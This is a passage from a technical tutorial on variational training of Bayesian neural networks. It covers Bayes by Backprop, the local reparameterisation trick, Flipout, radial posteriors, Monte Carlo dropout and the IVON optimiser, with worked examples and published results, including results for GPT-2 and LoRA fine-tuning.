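This step is the reparameterisation trick. All the randomness now sits in $\epsilon$, whose distribution does not depend on $\mu$ or $\sigma$, so the chain rule gives the gradients of the expected loss. With $g$ for the gradient of the batch loss at the sampled weight, they are the averages of $g$ and of $g\epsilon$. Adding the gradient of the KL divergence, divided by $N$, gives the single-sample estimates

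$$\Delta_\mu = g + \frac{\mu}{N\sigma_p^2}, \qquad \Delta_\sigma = g\,\epsilon + \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \Delta_\rho = \frac{\Delta_\sigma}{1 + e^{-\rho}}.$$

The whole loop is short:

```
set mu to ordinary initial weights and rho to a constant, e.g. -5
repeat:
    pick a random batch of training examples
    sigma = log(1 + exp(rho))
    eps   = standard Gaussian noise, one number per weight
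    w     = mu + sigma * eps
    g     = gradient of the mean batch loss at w   (forward + backward pass)

    grad_mu    = g + mu / (N * sigma_p^2)
    grad_sigma = g * eps + (sigma / sigma_p^2 - 1 / sigma) / N
    grad_rho   = grad_sigma / (1 + exp(-rho))

    mu  = mu  - learning_rate * grad_mu
    rho = rho - learning_rate * grad_rho
```

For the weight with $\mu = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.05$, under a prior with $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and with $N = 50{,}000$, a draw of $\epsilon = 0.8$ gives $w = 0.14$. If the backward pass returns $g = 0.01$, the gradient is $0.01 + 0.00005$ with respect to $\mu$ and $0.008 - 0.000375$ with respect to $\sigma$. The negative term comes from the KL divergence, which favours a wider posterior here.

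A single value of $g\epsilon$ gives very little information about the right spread. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, the gradient at the sampled weight is roughly $h\sigma\epsilon$ plus batch noise, so the average of $g\epsilon$ is $h\sigma$. If $\sigma = 0.05$ is the best spread for this weight, that average must be 0.000375 to cancel the KL term. The draw above gave 0.008, about 21 times as much. The main practical difficulty of the method is estimating such a small average from samples that fluctuate this widely.

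The prior width stays fixed in this loop. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent and got worse results. They think that because the prior has few parameters, it quickly fits the poor weights at the start of training and then keeps the weights close to those values.

### Predicting with sampled networks

A prediction averages the softmax probabilities of $S$ networks drawn from $q$. The standard error of this average falls as $1/\sqrt{S}$. If the probability of some class varies between sampled networks with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is about 0.09 with five samples and 0.02 with 100.

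*Uncertainty Quality*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, used 1,000 samples for its plots but found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, used 20 for networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. They estimated the uncertainty in the forces from the samples, but predicted the forces from a single pass with every weight at its mean, because individual samples varied so much that averaging them gave worse forces. Averaging is the correct Bayesian method, but with a wide posterior and few samples it can be less accurate than using the mean weights.

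### The 2015 results

Blundell and colleagues tested the algorithm on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, with networks of two hidden layers. They compared it with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and with dropout, which sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. The table gives the percentage of test digits each network misclassified.

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
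|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, no regularisation | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| SGD with dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

With 10,000 test images, differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points may be due to chance. The Gaussian prior, which corresponds to L2 weight decay, did no better than no regularisation. The mixture prior, whose narrower Gaussian had a standard deviation between 0.0003 and 0.0025, did better, but on the larger networks it only matched dropout. Ten years later, Farris and colleagues found that an ensemble of five ordinary networks beat variational ones on most measures of accuracy and uncertainty.

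The learned spreads can also be used to prune the network, by ranking weights by $|\mu|/\sigma$ and removing the lowest. In a network with 2.4 million weights, setting the lowest-ranked 95% to zero raised the test error only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

### Why the gradients are noisy

The loop above draws one set of weights for the whole batch. An unlucky draw affects every example, and averaging over the batch does not remove the error. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, put this into a formula. Let $V$ be the variance of the estimate from one example and $C$ the covariance between the estimates from two examples that share a draw. For a batch of $B$ examples, the variance of the average is

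$$\frac{V}{B} + \frac{B-1}{B}\,C.$$

Only the first term shrinks as the batch grows. With $V = 1$ and $C = 0.01$, the variance is 0.018 for a batch of 128 and 0.010 for a batch of 8,192, so 64 times more computation removes less than half of it. With independent draws, the variance for the larger batch would be 0.00012. In *Flipout*, Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018) measured this levelling-off in several architectures and found that it began at batch sizes between 100 and 1,000.

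Drawing separate weights for every example would make $C$ zero, but a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units would then need a million random numbers per example. Kingma and colleagues noticed that the weights affect the loss only through the sums that enter the units. If $a_i$ are the inputs to a layer and the weights are independent Gaussians, the sum $b_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$ is itself Gaussian:

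$$b_j \sim \mathcal{N}\Bigl(\sum_i a_i\mu_{ij},\; \sum_i a_i^2\sigma_{ij}^2\Bigr).$$

So one can draw $b_j$ directly instead of drawing the weights. This is the local reparameterisation trick. For inputs 1 and 2 and weights with means 0.1 and 0.3 and standard deviations 0.05 and 0.1, $b_j$ has mean 0.7 and variance $0.0025 + 0.04 = 0.0425$. The trick needs one random number per unit and training example, and it makes the draws independent across examples.

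The trick also lowers the variance for a single example, because the gradient for each weight's spread depends on one noise variable per unit instead of a thousand. In a network trained for ten epochs on MNIST with batches of 1,000, the gradient variance in the top layer was 49,000 with shared weights, 14,000 with separate weights for each example and 7,800 with the trick. An epoch took 7.4 seconds with the trick and 1,635 with separate weights. This 200-fold speed-up matters little in practice, because hardly anyone draws separate weights and a shared draw already takes little compute. After 100 epochs, the gradient variance with the trick was still about 20 times that of training without weight noise.

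The formula for $b_j$ gives the exact distribution only if each weight acts once per example. A convolutional filter applies the same weights at many positions in an image, which makes its outputs correlated, and drawing them independently ignores that. Flipout covers this case. It keeps one shared noise matrix $\Delta W$ and flips the signs of its entries differently for each example $n$:

$$\Delta W_n = \Delta W \circ r_n s_n^\top,$$

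where $r_n$ and $s_n$ are vectors of random plus and minus ones and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero, so the flipped matrix has the same distribution as the original and the gradient stays unbiased. The flips are cheap because the code can apply one vector of signs to the layer's inputs and the other to its outputs, without ever building a matrix for each example.

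Wen and colleagues split the covariance $C$ into a part from the signs, which Flipout removes, and a part from the shared magnitudes. The second part was so small in all their networks that the variance kept falling as $1/B$ up to batches of about 8,000. The table compares the options for a layer of 1,000 × 1,000 weights and a batch of 128.

| Scheme | Random numbers drawn | Matrix products | Covariance between examples |
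|---|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 1 million | 1 | All of $C$ |
| Flipout | 1 million, plus 256,000 signs | 2 | Small remainder |
| Local reparameterisation | 128,000 | 2 | None |
| Separate weights per example | 128 million | 128 small ones | None |

The second matrix product roughly doubles the computation per update unless the hardware can run both products at once. With batches of 8,192, Flipout needed about a third of the iterations that shared draws needed, for a net speed-up of 1.5. At small batch sizes $V/B$ dominates, and the extra computation may not help. Flipout also fails if two passes have to use identical weights. Farris and colleagues had to drop it from their main comparison because they compute forces by differentiating the energy, and the second pass would have drawn new signs.

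### Samples far from the mean

Draws from a mean-field Gaussian over many weights lie far from the mean, even when the independent noise in each weight is small. If all $D$ weights have standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance is almost always about $\sigma\sqrt{D}$. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 512 input and 512 output channels has 2.36 million weights, so $\sqrt{D} = 1{,}536$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a draw is almost always about 77 from the mean, and two draws are about 109 from each other.

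In *Radial Bayesian Neural Networks*, Farquhar, Osborne and Gal (2019) attribute the failures of mean-field training in large networks to this geometry. In a layer with 512 channels, they found that the variance of the gradients exploded once $\sigma$ passed about 0.3. The common prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1)$ pulls every $\sigma$ towards 1, well above that threshold. In one of their runs, training accuracy began to fall after about 150 epochs while the total objective kept improving, because the optimiser was still reducing the KL term even though this made the noisy loss worse.

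Their remedy changes how the noise enters:

$$w = \mu + \sigma \circ \frac{\epsilon}{\|\epsilon\|}\, r, \qquad r \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

Dividing $\epsilon$ by its length leaves a random direction, and the scalar $r$ sets the distance from the mean. For a given $\sigma$, this distance no longer grows with $D$. The extra computation is one normalisation per layer.

Comparing the two at the same $\sigma$ overstates the advantage of the radial version, though. Its noise in each weight has variance $\sigma^2/D$, so the KL term pulls $\sigma$ towards $\sigma_p\sqrt{D}$ instead of $\sigma_p$. If the loss is roughly quadratic around the means, the best radial posterior has the same variance per weight as the best Gaussian one. The benefit then has to come from the shape of the distribution, which puts many draws near the mean, or from stopping training before the spreads have grown, which probably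 matters a lot.

The radial posterior was easier to train than the ordinary Gaussian on a network of 1.3 million weights that detects diabetic eye disease. Farquhar and colleagues tried 86 random combinations of settings, and 82% did barely better than guessing with the Gaussian, against 39% with the radial posterior. The advantage did not carry over to the much smaller networks of Farris and colleagues, which had 2,642 weights for structures of titanium dioxide. When training data were scarce, the radial posterior had the largest errors on these networks and by far the worst negative log-likelihood.

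### The initial spread

Mean-field training works in practice largely because the variances are kept small. A common recipe is to train the means with the ordinary loss first, then start the variances at around $10^{-6}$ and stop training early. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on a network with 15 million weights for the eye-disease task. They measured the probability that the network ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, which is 50% for guessing. It was 63.6% without the recipe and 93.9% with it.

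The starting value of $\sigma$ has a lasting effect because $\rho$ behaves like the logarithm of $\sigma$ when $\sigma$ is small, and Adam typically moves each parameter by no more than about one learning rate per step. Going from $\sigma = 0.001$ to $0.05$ means moving $\rho$ from −6.9 to −3.0. At a learning rate of 0.0001 this takes at least 39,000 steps, or about 100 epochs with 50,000 examples and batches of 128. In a shorter run, the final $\sigma$ depends mostly on its starting value and only weakly on the data. Farquhar and colleagues similarly object that a network trained this way is close to an ordinary network and that its $q$ is not the optimum of the ELBO.

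Recent practice is still similar. When Farris and colleagues searched for the best settings, they found posterior scales between 0.00002 and 0.002, with prior widths of 0.16 to 0.39. Their variational networks also depended more on the random starting point than the ensembles did.

### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout adds random noise to a network during training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on at prediction time and averaging the outputs of several passes, a method now called Monte Carlo dropout. In regression, the variance of the outputs plus the noise variance $s^2$ is used as the measure of uncertainty.

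Dropping a unit can be interpreted as setting all the weights that leave it to zero. Under the approximate posterior, each such group of weights equals its learned values with probability $1 - d$ and zero with probability $d$, where $d$ is the dropout rate. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) points out that sampling from this distribution is identical to applying dropout.

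The KL divergence from a Gaussian prior is strictly infinite here, because $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of points. The usual way out replaces each point by an extremely narrow Gaussian of fixed width, whose cost is a huge constant that training can ignore. What remains is an L2 penalty. Gal and Ghahramani use a length-scale $l$, which makes the prior $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/l^2)$ (a longer $l$ gives smoother functions), and arrive at the relation

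$$\tau = \frac{(1-d)\,l^2}{2N\lambda'},$$

where $\tau = 1/s^2$ is the noise precision and the penalty is $\lambda'\|w\|^2$ without the factor ½. With $\lambda = 2\lambda'$ and $\sigma_p = 1/l$, this becomes

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-d)\,s^2}{N\sigma_p^2}.$$

For a classifier, $s^2$ becomes 1. With $N = 50{,}000$, $\sigma_p = 0.2$ and $d = 0.5$, the matching weight decay is 0.00025, half the value that matches the same prior without dropout.

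This conversion is easy to get wrong. The 2015 paper uses $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, while Gal's thesis uses it for the probability of dropping one. Most current software also divides the surviving outputs by $1 - d$ during training, so the stored weights are smaller than the ones in the formula. This moves the factor $1 - d$ to the denominator and changes the example's answer from 0.00025 to 0.001. The thesis chapter also mistakenly equates $\lambda' = 0.00004$ with $l = 5$ for $N = 5{,}000$, $\tau = 10$ and a dropout rate of one half, but its own formula gives $l = 2.8$.

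Researchers dispute whether the result should be called Bayesian, and the one-weight regression shows why. Applying dropout with $d = 0.5$ to its single input and minimising the objective gives a learned value of 1.88, the MAP estimate. Under the approximate posterior, the slope is then 1.88 or 0 with equal probability, which gives a standard deviation of 0.94, compared with 0.26 for the exact posterior. With a hundred copies of each data point, the exact posterior's standard deviation falls to 0.027, while the dropout value rises slightly to 1.01, because the method does not adjust a fixed dropout rate to the amount of data.

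Dropping a network's only input is an unfair test of dropout, and Gal's chapter avoids it by switching dropout off in the first layer. In wide layers the zeros average out and the outputs vary more smoothly. But the objection remains. In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) found that on problems with exact solutions MC dropout gives zero probability to the true model, and that the multiple peaks in its predictions come from the design of dropout, not the true posterior. *Unreliable Uncertainty Estimates with Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025) lists strong sensitivity to the dropout settings among the known problems.

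Gaussian dropout multiplies each input by noise from $\mathcal{N}(1, \alpha)$ instead of zeroing it. Kingma and colleagues showed that training with it and without weight decay is variational inference only under a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to $1/|w|$ and has infinite mass near zero. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) shows that the posterior then generally has infinite mass too, so there is no distribution for $q$ to approximate.

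### Memory and computing time

ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 25.6 million weights, which take 102 MB as 32-bit numbers. A mean-field version stores a mean and a spread for each weight, which makes 51.2 million numbers, or 205 MB. Adam also stores a gradient and two running averages for each of these numbers, so training takes 410 MB for the standard network and 819 MB for the mean-field version, which needs another 102 MB for the sampled weights. Variational optimisers such as IVON avoid most of this extra memory by deriving the spread from a running average they already store. The table counts passes through the network, with five samples per prediction.

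| Method | Stored numbers | Cost of a training step | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 25.6 million | 1 | 1 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 25.6 million | 1 | 5 |
| Mean-field, shared draw | 51.2 million | 1, plus sampling | 5 |
| Mean-field, Flipout | 51.2 million | About 2 | 5 |
| Ensemble of five | 128 million | 5 | 5 |

Gillis and Trappenberg say the appeal of Monte Carlo dropout is that it needs no change to training beyond the dropout layers. Gal and Ghahramani argued that its forward passes can run in parallel and so take no extra time, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) objects that small devices may lack the capacity for this.

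Measured times are often worse than the counts alone would imply. Blundell and colleagues reported that an iteration took about twice as long as with dropout. In the eye-disease experiments of 2019, an epoch took 16.0 minutes for the mean-field network and 5.6 for Monte Carlo dropout, although both stored the same number of parameters. Farris and colleagues give the most detailed recent timings. They ran all their methods on one Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card with the full titanium dioxide data.

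| Method | Seconds per epoch | Total training, hours | Prediction on the test set, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local reparameterisation | 1.58 | 1.16 | 0.64 |
| Radial | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.22 per member | 1.30 for all five | 0.03 |

Training one variational network took about as long as training the whole ensemble. At prediction, the variational networks were more than 20 times slower. A factor of four comes from using 20 samples rather than five ensemble members, and the rest comes from each pass taking five times as long. Much of the running time of a 2,642-weight network is overhead, so these ratios probably overstate the gap for a ResNet-50.

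The repeated passes are a serious obstacle on small processors. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, avoids them by using the mean and variance formulas of the local reparameterisation trick without drawing samples. Each layer passes on a mean and a variance for every unit, and at each non-linearity the method replaces the true output distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. A single pass replaces all the samples, and on embedded ARM processors it ran several orders of magnitude faster than straightforward sampling. However, the method adds a second approximation to the variational one, since the units' values are not really Gaussian.

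## Variational training of large networks

Bayes by Backprop is hard to use on large networks, partly because its gradients for the weights' standard deviations are noisy. When Osawa and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 in 2019, they could train only the smallest of their three image classifiers, which took 800 epochs to reach 64.6% accuracy. A natural-gradient method reached 67.3% on the same network in 210 epochs. Researchers have used its successors to train language models with hundreds of millions of weights. In these optimisers, the weight-decay setting also determines the prior.

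### Steps measured by the change in the distribution

Ordinary gradient descent limits how far the parameters move, which is a poor measure of how much a distribution changes. If the mean of a Gaussian with fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ shifts by $d$, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. For $d = 0.1$ this is 0.005 nats when $\sigma = 1$ and 50 nats when $\sigma = 0.01$. Natural-gradient descent measures its steps by this divergence. It multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, which measures how fast the distribution changes as its parameters change. For the mean of a Gaussian the Fisher information is $1/\sigma^2$, so the natural gradient is the ordinary gradient times $\sigma^2$, which makes the steps smaller for weights with narrower distributions.

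Khan (2025) points out in *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* that the Fisher information also appears in the condition that the best $q$ satisfies, so no variational method can avoid it. Khan expects methods that ignore it to reach the same solution more slowly.

Khan, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam*, applied this to the mean-field Gaussian. Write $L'$ and $L''$ for the first and second derivatives of the average loss with respect to one weight, and $\gamma$ for a step size between 0 and 1. The natural-gradient update is

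$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \gamma\left(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L''] + \frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}\right), \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \gamma\,\sigma^2\left(N\,\mathbb{E}_q[L'] + \frac{\mu}{\sigma_p^2}\right),$$

where the second formula uses the new $\sigma^2$. The precision moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the data's curvature plus the prior precision, the same sum that gives the best spread.

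In the one-weight regression with $\gamma = 1$, a single step from any starting point gives the exact posterior. Starting from $\mu = 5$, the new precision is $14 + 1 = 15$, the bracketed term in the second formula is $41.8 + 5 = 46.8$, and the new mean is $5 - 46.8/15 = 1.88$. Khan proves more generally that one step of size 1 gives the same result as Bayes' rule whenever the likelihood and prior have matching forms. A neural network needs many small steps because its curvature changes as the weights change.

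To see the resemblance to Adam, define $\delta = 1/(N\sigma_p^2)$ and write the variance as $\sigma^2 = 1/(N(h + \delta))$. The update becomes

$$h \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_q[L''], \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \gamma\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[L'] + \delta\mu}{h + \delta}.$$

Like Adam, this update keeps a running average for each weight and uses it to scale the step. Unlike Adam, it averages curvature instead of squared gradients, divides by the average without taking a square root, and evaluates the gradient at weights drawn from $q$. The running average also gives the spread of each weight, so the optimiser does not have to store or train a separate $\rho$.

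### From variational online Newton to IVON

Khan and colleagues called this algorithm variational online Newton (VON). It can fail where the loss curves downwards, because a negative $h + \delta$ would mean a negative variance. Their variational online Gauss-Newton method (VOGN) therefore replaces the curvature with the average of the squared gradients of individual examples, which is never negative. Most software returns only the average gradient of a batch, so they also proposed Vadam, which needs less computation because it squares this average, as Adam does.

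Squaring the average gradient can give a far smaller number than averaging the squared gradients. If the gradients of 128 examples vary independently around zero with variance $V$, the average of their squares is $V$ in expectation, but the square of their average is only $V/128$. An optimiser that uses the square of the average as curvature makes the posterior much too wide.

Osawa and colleagues scaled up VOGN with momentum, batch normalisation and 128 graphics cards. They trained a ResNet-18 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. VOGN reached 67.4% validation accuracy, against 66.4% for Adam and 67.8% for SGD. Its calibration error was 0.029, less than half that of either Adam or SGD, but computing a gradient for each example raised the time per epoch from 44 to 76 seconds. They also had to add a damping constant to the denominator of the update,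 which has no counterpart in the prior and makes the posterior narrower.

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed both the extra computation and the damping. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), estimates curvature from the ordinary batch gradient and the noise that is already in the weights. As in Bayes by Backprop, the product $g\epsilon$ averages about $h\sigma$, so IVON divides it by $\sigma$ to estimate $h$. In the notation used here, with `N_eff` for the effective sample size (normally $N$), the loop is:

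```
set mu to ordinary initial weights, h to a constant h0, m to 0
repeat:
    sigma = 1 / sqrt(N_eff * (h + delta))
    eps   = standard Gaussian noise, one number per weight
    w     = mu + sigma * eps
    g     = gradient of the mean batch loss at w   (forward + backward pass)

    h_new = g * (w - mu) / sigma^2
    m     = b1 * m + (1 - b1) * g
    h     = b2 * h + (1 - b2) * h_new
            + 0.5 * (1 - b2)^2 * (h - h_new)^2 / (h + delta)
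    mu    = mu - learning_rate * (m + delta * mu) / (h + delta)
```

(The start-up correction for `m` is omitted.) The last term in the update of $h$ keeps the variance positive. With $x = (1-b_2)(h_{\text{new}} - h)/(h+\delta)$, the update multiplies $h + \delta$ by $1 + x + x^2/2$, which is at least one half.

A single curvature estimate is as noisy as the spread gradient in Bayes by Backprop. For the weight with $\mu = 0.1$, $\sigma = 0.05$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the best spread corresponds to $h = 0.0075$. The draw $\epsilon = 0.8$ with gradient 0.01 gives an estimate of $0.01 \times 0.04/0.0025 = 0.16$, again 21 times too large. IVON reduces this noise by averaging the estimates over very many steps. With the recommended $b_2 = 0.99999$, this estimate moves $h$ only from 0.0075 to 0.0075015.

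Shen and colleagues compared the three curvature estimates by training a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. The squared batch gradient gave 88.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.070. VOGN's estimate gave 92.4% and 0.008, and IVON's gave 92.6% and 0.009 with 44% less memory than VOGN.

### Weight decay, the prior and the effective sample size

When IVON converges, $\mathbb{E}_q[L'] + \delta\mu = 0$. This is the stationary condition for the expected loss plus $\frac{\delta}{2}\|\mu\|^2$, so $\delta$ is the weight-decay coefficient $\lambda$. Unlike AdamW, IVON divides the decay term and the gradient by the same scale, so every weight has the same penalty coefficient.

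The same $\delta$ sets the spread. The posterior precision is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} = N_{\text{eff}}\,h + N_{\text{eff}}\,\delta,$$

where the first term comes from the data and the second is the prior precision. With $N_{\text{eff}} = N$ this gives $\sigma_p = 1/\sqrt{N\delta}$, the usual conversion formula. Shen and colleagues used $\delta = 0.00005$ on ImageNet, which corresponds to $\sigma_p = 0.125$.

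IVON users often choose an effective sample size $N_{\text{eff}}$ other than $N$, especially when fine-tuning on small data sets. With 1,000 training examples, $h$ initialized to 0.01 and $\delta = 0.00001$, using $N_{\text{eff}} = N$ would give an initial posterior standard deviation of 0.32, much larger than most pretrained weights. Raising $N_{\text{eff}}$ to a million lowers it to 0.01. If $N_{\text{eff}}$ is too high, the posterior becomes so narrow that sampling has almost no effect.

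Abdennadher and Garner (2026), in *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs*, describe the effective sample size as balancing the likelihood against the prior. That holds only if the prior precision stays fixed. If $\delta$ stays fixed, as in ordinary use, IVON approximates

$$\bigl[\,p(\text{data} \mid w)\;p(w)\,\bigr]^{N_{\text{eff}}/N}, \qquad p(w) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(0,\,1/(N\delta)\bigr),$$

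which raises both factors to the same power. This is a cold posterior with temperature $T = N/N_{\text{eff}}$. To leave the prior alone and temper only the likelihood, one has to lower $\delta$ in proportion as $N_{\text{eff}}$ rises, and the KL weight is then $\beta = N/N_{\text{eff}}$.

The starting value $h_0$ can matter more than the prior. Shen and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for 200,000 steps with $h_0 = 0.5$ and $b_2 = 0.99999$, so a fraction $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of the starting value is still in $h$ at the end. For a weight that has no effect on the loss, the variational optimum is the prior, whose standard deviation is 0.32 at their $\delta = 0.0002$, but IVON would leave the weight's standard deviation at about 0.017. When they varied $h_0$, ResNet-20 got 9.9% accuracy (chance level) at 0.001, 86.7% at 0.01 and 92.7% at 0.5. IVON's posterior therefore depends partly on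 how training begins, as does the posterior from Bayes by Backprop when it starts with small variances.

### GPT-2 and ResNets from scratch

Shen and colleagues trained three sizes of the GPT-2 language model on 49.2 billion tokens of web text, with AdamW and with IVON. They measured run time and memory for the two smaller models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better.

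| Weights | Perplexity, AdamW | Perplexity, IVON | Gain in nats per token | Hours, AdamW | Hours, IVON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 | 0.011 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 | 0.028 | 37.5 | 44.7 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 | 0.031 | – | – |

IVON took 19 to 23% longer, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the sampling step and unoptimised code. The perplexities have no error bars. The gain for the smallest model is no larger than the effect of the random seed in Liu and colleagues' runs, so it could be chance. The gains for the other two models are probably real. The AdamW settings came from earlier work, and the IVON settings came from a search on a smaller model. The result is still remarkable because nobody had trained language models of this size variationally before.

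The image classification experiments compared IVON with AdamW and SGD. In the table, "mean" is a single network with every weight set to $\mu$, and "sampled" averages the predictions of 64 networks drawn from the posterior.

| Network and data | Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 |
| | SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 |
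| | IVON, mean | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 |
| | IVON, sampled | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 64.1% | 3.357 | 0.278 |
| | SGD | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| | IVON, mean | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
| | IVON, sampled | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

AdamW is a weak baseline here because it overfits badly on the smaller data set. IVON is less than one point more accurate than SGD, and most of its improvement is in calibration. On CIFAR-100 the mean network has a higher calibration error than SGD, so the calibration benefit there comes entirely from sampling, which takes 64 passes per prediction.

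IVON works poorly with batch normalisation. Shen and colleagues leave the reasons to future research and use a different normalisation layer in their ImageNet network. Osawa and colleagues did not have this problem with VOGN.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, a mixture of five separately trained IVON posteriors had a lower negative log-likelihood (0.179) than an ensemble of five SGD networks (0.198) or a single IVON posterior (0.219). An earlier version of the mixture won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored entries by how closely their predictions matched those of a near-exact posterior.

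### Later work on IVON

Most of the follow-up papers share authors with the original paper, and there seems to be no independent replication of its GPT-2 or ImageNet runs. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) retrained the 125-million-weight GPT-2 and added a correction that reduces gradient noise. Perplexity fell each time the correction started, but the correction needed extra gradient computations and did about as well as tripling the batch size, which took the same amount of computation.

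Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images and let them abstain when unsure. IVON helped most where users tolerate an error rate of 1% or less. They ranked answers by average probability minus the standard deviation across 64 sampled networks, so an answer on which the samples disagree counts as less certain. They also found that the best learning rate and the best $h_0$ depend strongly on each other, which reduces the search to one dimension.

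Variational training also tends to end in flatter regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights matter less. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, explain this through the stability of gradient descent. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ diverges if $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, and in real networks the largest curvature tends to hover near that limit. Now add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the weight, average the gradient over $S$ draws, and let $\mu$ be the distance from the minimum. The expected loss falls only if

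$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + \sigma^2/(S\mu^2)}.$$

More noise or fewer draws lower the limit on curvature, which is half that of gradient descent when $\sigma^2/S = \mu^2$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, curvature followed the predicted limit, and networks with lower curvature had higher test accuracy. This does not show that flatness caused the higher accuracy, because halving the weights in a normalised layer quadruples the curvature without changing any predictions.

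Tests of IVON by other groups have given mixed results. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) measured how well classifiers trained on images of clothing distinguish them from unfamiliar images. IVON scored 0.82, Monte Carlo dropout 0.81, SGD 0.67 and AdamW 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)*, which proposes a rival method, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds for a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples, even after an exhaustive search for settings. A 2026 comparison also ranked IVON low on small image tasks. Its long averages suit long training runs, which may explain its poor results on small problems.

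Kim (2026), in *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, drops the ELBO and trains $q$ so that the gradient of its log density matches that of the posterior. This is meant to avoid the ELBO's tendency to settle on one mode, and the method scales to Vision Transformers. Kim's convergence proof assumes a family of distributions rich enough to fit the posterior. A Gaussian family does not meet that condition because a neural network's posterior is not Gaussian.

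### Adapters for language models

It is much cheaper to treat only part of a network as random. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune language models, the pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ stays fixed and training learns a small correction:

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and $r = 8$, the two factors have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million in $W_0$. A distribution over the factors therefore takes little memory.

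A zero-mean Gaussian prior on $A$ and $B$ centres $W$ on $W_0$, so weight decay pulls the model towards its pretrained state instead of towards zero. Under this prior, each entry of the correction $W - W_0$ is a sum of products of Gaussians, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

In *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the three-billion-weight Llama-3.2 model on six sets of commonsense questions. They compared IVON with AdamW, with a Laplace approximation fitted after AdamW training, and with BLoB, an adapter version of Bayes by Backprop that treats only $A$ as random. The table shows results averaged over the six sets.

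| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 0.187 | 1.74 |
| IVON, mean | 80.8% | 0.133 | 0.80 |
| IVON, 10 samples | 80.7% | 0.101 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, mean | 80.1% | 0.109 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 0.054 | 0.52 |
| AdamW + Laplace | 79.2% | 0.082 | 0.55 |

IVON has the best accuracy, but BLoB and Laplace are better calibrated. For the IVON results, the 10% of adapter weights with the largest posterior variance were also set to zero after training. This pruning noticeably improved calibration, so the table does not isolate the effect of the optimiser. IVON added negligible training time, since sampling and the optimiser update took 1.5 milliseconds of a step that lasted about 170.

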